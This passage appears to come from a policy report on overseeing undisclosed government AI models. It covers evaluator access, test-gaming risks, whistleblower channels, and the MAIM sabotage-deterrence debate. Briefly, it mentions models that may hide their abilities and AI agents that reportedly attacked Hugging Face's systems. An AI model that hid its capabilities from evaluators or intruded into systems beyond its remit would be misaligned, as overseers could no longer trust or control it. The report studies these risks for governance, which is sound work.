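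The export controls of June 2026 had the same gap. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. Some reports suggest a successor finished training later that month, so foreign employees could in principle have worked with a stronger model than the one they were barred from using.

The institute proposes three ways to fix this:

- interpret the existing voluntary framework, which already mentions "model(s) under development", as covering internal models
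- require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a model equals or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark
- have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do and how much compute they use

The first option is easy to adopt, but it can be ignored because participation stays voluntary. The second would catch most of what the institute cares about, but it probably needs a new legal basis. Section 3(c) isn't a direct obstacle because it concerns licences, not access, but a president who had just promised not to create mandatory approvals would still face an argument about the second option. Somebody also has to run a classified test on every promising internal model. The institute estimates that over half of the researchers at leading companies are foreign nationals, few of whom could get clearance to see the questions.

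Monthly reports are cheaper and create fewer copies for a thief to steal. But a model that finished training the day after a report would go unmentioned for a month, which is half of the institute's estimated two-month lead. Companies would also write their own reports. All three options rely on a hacking benchmark, so they would miss a model with unusual skill in biology or persuasion until officials built tests for those skills, which the institute wants to happen eventually.

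A deeper objection is that mandatory access would give the NSA, a secretive agency, every company's best hacking model, a collection no single company has. That would help defence if the agency reports the flaws it finds, but the proposal adds no supervision of what the agency does with the models.

### Evaluators with clearances

An agency could let independent specialists with clearances test its model and report to a legislature or a court. The specialists would catch problems that a small development team is prone to miss, such as safeguards that fail under pressure. But they would miss a model that nobody had told them about, and could miss a fault that appears only in live operations, which agencies would be least willing to let them watch.

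Intelligence oversight already gives some independent people access to secret work. In Britain, judges and inspectors under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner examine the intelligence agencies' surveillance, advised by a panel of technical experts. In the United States, the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance can appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue against the government. These arrangements mostly cover surveillance powers, and none was designed to test a model's behaviour. Such oversight is also fragile. The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president removed three of its members.

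The evaluators' own secrets are a further difficulty. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say there is a privacy problem when the evaluator needs to know something the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep private. For example, evaluators might need to see intercepted messages in an agency's training data. The agency might need to see their test questions, because it will want to watch the evaluators to make sure they don't copy anything.

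A model's owner can prepare for a test if it knows the questions in advance. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from details such as steering-wheel position, and to pollute less during the test. A model's owner wouldn't need software to recognise a test, because it knows when the test is taking place and controls the machine running the model.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss three remedies. If both sides could agree on a trusted intermediary, it could see their secrets and pass on only the results. Cryptography can already prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights, but Bucknall and colleagues know of no method that guarantees the owner isn't recording the questions. The third remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs a computation without letting the machine's owner look inside. This has worked in one early demonstration,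 but the demonstration could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

In the meantime, evaluators could take the simpler step of recording a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, which an inspector could later check against the copy in use. This would reveal whether an agency had deployed a different model from the one tested, but not whether it had changed the software around the weights. No intelligence agency is publicly known to use any of these methods on a model.

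### Warnings that have to travel upwards

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the American government could run one large AI project without its leaders missing a danger that the engineers had seen. She wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. AI companies' policies have set this factor at two, four or six for new tests. If compute grew 64-fold, there would be six reports with a factor of two, three with a factor of four, and two with a factor of six.

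For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that carries intelligence about imminent threats to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one. So intelligence agencies can get an urgent message to the top quickly, but CRITIC can't ensure that anyone there acts on it.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also wants any technician to be able to stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board with legal authority from Congress would decide whether the run could restart. A spy in the project could use this power for sabotage and disguise it as caution. She accepts some of that risk and thinks requiring senior approval early would limit it.

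The scheme would catch warnings that middle managers would prefer not to pass on. It would miss dangers that nobody on the project noticed and uses that the leadership wanted. It also suits very large projects better than small ones. The example fine-tuning run in the hardware comparison used about 0.3% as much compute as the frontier run, so it would never trigger a rule based on doubling. For narrow models, the scheme would have to rely almost entirely on the list of abilities.

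### Whistleblowers inside the fence

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only record an objection from those that must resolve it. The American nuclear regulator has a channel that must resolve objections. A panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the case, and the objector can appeal. She proposes something similar for AI, with a stand-in who argues the case so that the objector stays anonymous. On a team of seven, colleagues may soon work out who objected.

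Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchier. One law protects federal contractors' staff when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That standard is hard to meet for someone who suspects a model is hiding its abilities but can't prove it, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to accept a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The contractor law also excludes work for intelligence agencies. A separate statute protects those agencies' staff and contractors if they report to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but it leaves enforcement to the president.

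The system has partly worked. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, so it should have gone to Congress within a week, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress got it in late September only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. A similar complaint about a secret model would need an inspector equally willing to risk angering his superiors, and legislators who could understand it.

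Whistleblowers can reveal things no test would find, including that the model exists and what its owners intend to do with it. But if everyone on a small team believes in the project, no one will report it.

### Publication after a delay

A state could also promise to reveal its secret models once they are out of date. Classified American records normally become public after 25 years, with long extensions for intelligence sources, and GCHQ took 24 years to acknowledge Cocks's encryption method. AI models become outdated much faster, so two years after training a model, a state could probably publish its existence, purpose, approximate size and test results without helping a rival much, while keeping the weights and data secret.

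Delayed publication would let outsiders discover old mistakes and check what officials had told legislators at the time. Officials might also behave better if they knew the record would come out. But delayed publication can't stop a harm while it is happening, and the agency would have the strongest reasons to extend the delay for models that had gone wrong. A small-scale version already exists in the yearly count of disclosed flaws, which took more than a year to reach the public and omitted the most interesting number.

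### When the overseer depends on the overseen

Critics object that under nearly all of these arrangements, the overseers know mostly what the agency tells them. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge of the American surveillance court, said in 2013 that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" the government gave it. Senator Warner's account of Mythos came from a private briefing that he may have misunderstood. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to examine the agency.

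Even a supervisor who knows the truth may be barred from telling the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but couldn't lawfully say so. The public learned about the collection that June through Edward Snowden's leaks.

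The agencies reply that they supervise themselves far more closely than outsiders realise. Tim Kosiba said that using models "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" for compliance with the law, ExecutiveGov reports. Agencies have compliance officers who can read the raw records, and legislators who distrust an agency can cut its budget. Giving every overseer independent access to the systems would create many more ways for secrets to leak.

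An episode from 2009 supports both sides. The government told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records against an alert list in breach of the court's rules. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the required standard. The agency had found the problem and the government had reported it, as defenders of self-supervision would hope. But the practice had gone on since 2006, and the court had believed throughout that the NSA was following its rules. The NSA explained that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. The system was a database that engineers had designed and could in principle read line by line. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way, so an agency could give its overseers an honest account of its model and still be wrong.

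## How rival states deal with models they cannot see

A legislature can demand a briefing on its own state's models, even if the briefing is incomplete, but a rival state cannot. The rival has to decide how to respond to models that may not exist, and a state that does have a secret model has to decide how much to let its rival know.

### To hide or to reveal

The owner of a hacking model has to choose between deterring a rival and surprising it. The model deters nobody while it stays hidden, but it becomes less dangerous once the target knows about it and can prepare. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, stay about as dangerous after their owner announces them, because a rival cannot move its cities out of range.

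In an example with invented numbers, states A and B each have a hacking model that the other hasn't seen. A hidden model gives its owner intelligence worth 6 points, and the rival loses 6. If the owner reveals the model, the rival improves its defences and both figures fall to 2. But the rival also drops any plan for a destructive attack, because it now fears retaliation. The victim of such an attack would lose 50 points. While the model stays hidden, the chance of an attack is 2% in quiet times, an expected loss of 1 point, and 10% in a crisis, an expected loss of 5.

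If both states hide their models in quiet times, A gains 6 points from its own model, loses 6 to B's and loses 1 to risk, for a score of −1.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's score in quiet times | A's score in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Hide | −1 | −5 |
| Hide | Reveal | 3 | −1 |
| Reveal | Hide | −4 | −4 |
| Reveal | Reveal | 0 | 0 |

In quiet times, state A scores 3 points more by hiding its model, whatever state B does. The same is true for B, so both hide and score −1, although both would have scored 0 if they had revealed their models. In a crisis, A scores 1 point more by revealing, again whatever B does. Revealing is the better choice when the expected harm from the attacks it would deter is greater than the value of the lost surprise, which is 4 points here.

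If B has already assumed that A has a model and prepared for it, A's hidden model is worth 2 points to A instead of 6, and keeping it secret no longer gives A the advantage of surprise.

An announcement also has to be believable, since a state with no model could make the same one. A state can prove its claim by breaking into something and showing the result, but it then loses the flaws it used. That loss is large for an agency with one exploit as good as EternalBlue and small for one whose model finds new flaws every week, so a model should be easier to reveal than a single exploit.

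A state can gain some deterrence from a restricted model without announcing anything itself if the developer announces it, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the United States. If the NSA has an adapted version, rivals can only guess how much better it is.

### Planning for the worst

When both states hide their models, each has to plan without knowing what the other has. Suppose a state would lose 5 points by building a hacking model, and 100 points if its rival had one and it had none to find and fix its own flaws first. It should then build one whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the rival has one. The threshold is low because fine-tuning is cheap, and a lack of sightings does little to reduce the estimate because fine-tuning is hard to detect. The rival may then pick up a hint of the new project, raise its own estimate and expand its own programme, without either state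 having made a mistake.

A state that uses worst-case reasoning plans for any capability its rival could have, however unlikely. The best-known example is the American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That December, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles in service by mid-1959. By August 1958 they judged that it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the number in place to between 10 and 25, though historians usually put the true figure at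 about four.

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could produce if Soviet leaders gave missiles priority, but many politicians treated them as a forecast. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large deployment. He couldn't use them to calm the public without admitting to the flights, and the planes had covered only part of the country. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won.

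Kennedy's administration sped up its missile programmes in 1961, but fear of a gap doesn't explain the whole build-up, because the United States settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles several years after learning that it was well ahead. Khrushchev's bluff also backfired. American officials publicly described their lead in October 1961, and a year later he tried to put missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to offset the American lead.

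Satellites could settle the question because the missiles of the time needed large launch sites that were slow to build. A separate frontier laboratory would also need a large site. A fine-tuned hacking model needs no comparable site that satellites could photograph, so a mistaken belief in a "model gap" could last much longer than four years.

### How people in China reacted to Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, seems to reason the same way in his warning about Mythos. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* translates his phrase as "one-way transparency" and presents it as the view of "Chinese officials", but cites only Zhou. The Decoder reported him as saying that China still relied on a few security experts while the other side had copied a whole group of "hacker agents".

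Hu Zhe's Huxiu commentary, *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026), objects mainly to who controls access to Mythos. British financial institutions that wanted the model needed approval from Anthropic and the American government, and the article concludes that China must build its own. It adds that China has no system of this class "at the public level". That qualifier is almost no evidence of a secret Chinese system, because a careful Chinese commentator would include it whether or not one existed, but a suspicious American analyst could still read it as a hint.

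Both men were reacting to a model that its developer had announced, and neither speaks for the government. Their statements are evidence that revealing a model can prompt a rival to imitate it, an effect the two-state example left out, but they are weak evidence of how Beijing thinks about American models it hasn't heard of.

The clearest official statement of this kind came from Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. In November 2026 he said that the best protection against "the foreign SI" was for American laboratories to keep "their substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent was also talking about models he knew of, since he described Chinese models that hackers were already using. America and China have enough reason to race over the models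 they can see, and secret ones would make the race harder to judge.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals' fear of each other could hold back the most dangerous projects. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Every other state is in danger if that state loses control of its AI, and under its power if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and the researchers think those rivals could. Every state should then expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, and should see little point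 in starting one.

Rivals would have a ladder of options, from the mildest to the most severe:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secretly stealing weights, degrading training runs or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants by computer
- bombing the same targets
- threatening things that have nothing to do with AI

Secret sabotage is attractive to rival states because training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, so the victim may never know that anyone interfered. Building data centres underground wouldn't help the victim much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that they take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and rivals could still use hackers and insiders against them.

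MAIM relies on a threat to strike before a rival finishes its AI project, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already deter each other in this way by default, but that the arrangement needs to be maintained. They want states to make clear what they would do at each stage of escalation, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They compare the inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other fly unarmed planes over their territory to look for military preparations.

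MAIM isn't meant to stop ordinary military models. An agency could fine-tune a model to search intercepted calls or find software flaws without making a bid for dominance, but a rival would have to tell from outside whether the model was part of such a bid.

### What a saboteur would need to see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks rival states can't reliably tell what AI models the other is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and set off a needless attack. They might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late.

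Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are an unreliable guide to progress because a better training method can achieve more with the same hardware. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from two American administrations in January 2025. Progress could also come in a burst that ends before spies have understood it. Spies would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites. A spy who gets inside a rival's laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods, so the rival can't tell monitoring from theft.

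Even good analysts would make many false accusations, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose a state watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid. Its analysts flag a real bid 80% of the time and an ordinary project 10% of the time. On average they flag 0.8 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects, so if the state sabotaged every flagged project, about 70% of its targets would be ordinary projects. A state that knows its rival makes such errors may also decide to attack before the rival mistakenly attacks it.

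The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions the common assumption that great powers will know when a competitor is close to superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, also argues that states couldn't monitor the proposed red lines and that sabotage might not delay a project for long.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce it. The one red line they propose is AI systems developing their successors with no human involvement. They say most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that point,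 which would leave time to act. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals' projects easier to see, but they don't answer Arnold's narrower point that threats of sabotage can't produce stability if states often misjudge whom to threaten. MAIM also gives states a new reason to hide, because rivals can sabotage only what they find. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that hardens its project and refuses all talks to give itself away. That may be true of a state that spends years digging a bunker, but much less so of one that trains its model inside a company's existing data centre.

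Hendrycks and colleagues also write that a single zero-day in an iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A secret state laboratory on an isolated network would be a harder target. MAIM is therefore most convincing for large commercial projects, which rivals can already see.

### Warning each other of accidents

States can make some agreements about their military models without giving them up. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and neither had to scrap a warhead.

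At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements differed slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026" and called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for keeping it under human control.

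The US and Chinese governments haven't publicly defined what counts as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the trigger to be something more serious, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Companies can also be slow to find out about incidents, as OpenAI was after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

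Reporting an accident is harder when the model involved is undisclosed, because a warning could reveal that the model exists. A state could tell the victim only what it needs, such as which networks an agent had entered and how to shut it out, without saying who made the agent or why. But the victim couldn't check whether the intrusion was an accident, and a state caught spying would be tempted to claim that it was.

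The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue, to be held in Shenzhen, would cover testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Reuters, Bloomberg and VOA reports on that meeting mention neither a formal session of the dialogue nor a working channel.

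### Keeping a human involved

The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was a limit on the military use of AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions".

The only evidence for this agreement is the account of one American official, Bessent. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. There is a written precedent for nuclear weapons, since President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024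 that humans should control the decision to use them.

A limit on use suits states that want to keep their models secret because they can accept it without declaring anything, but this also means nobody can check whether they comply. Bessent's wording is also loose. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That probably doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a ministry's email, and it certainly doesn't cover a model that only searches for flaws.

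Having a human involved in the decision may not add much either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an enemy. He warned that the pressure to decide quickly could lead commanders to rely on the machine's recommendations unless states define which decisions humans must make.

### Declared sites and limits on compute

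States could also tell each other where their large data centres are, except for the military ones. Nuclear-armed states such as the United States and China already let international inspectors into civilian nuclear sites of their choosing while keeping weapons sites closed. A similar rule for AI would make it harder to hide a frontier training run inside a company's data centre, but the state could move the run to an exempt military site.

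A cap on the compute exempt from inspection would make it hard for states to train a frontier model in secret, but leave them free to adapt existing ones. Suppose each state could keep 20,000 H100-equivalents free from inspection. The example frontier run takes 240 million chip-hours, so it would last 500 days on those chips instead of 100. The same chips could supply all the compute used to fine-tune OpenAegis, the model for finding software flaws, in under ten hours.

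The cap would have to keep falling as training methods improve. If they keep getting three times as efficient each year, the 500-day run would take 167 days after one year and 56 after two. A cap also would not constrain a state that gets a company's finished weights, by contract or theft. Neither country has accepted the inspections needed to enforce a cap.

For now, the only limits on compute between the two countries are those the United States imposes on its own. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent expects no other change in the policy on Nvidia's exports. Such controls may slow a Chinese project, but they don't let American officials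 see it. Officials could at least ask the owner of a rented chip in a foreign data centre about its customer, but they would have no such owner to ask about a Chinese-made chip in a Chinese military building.
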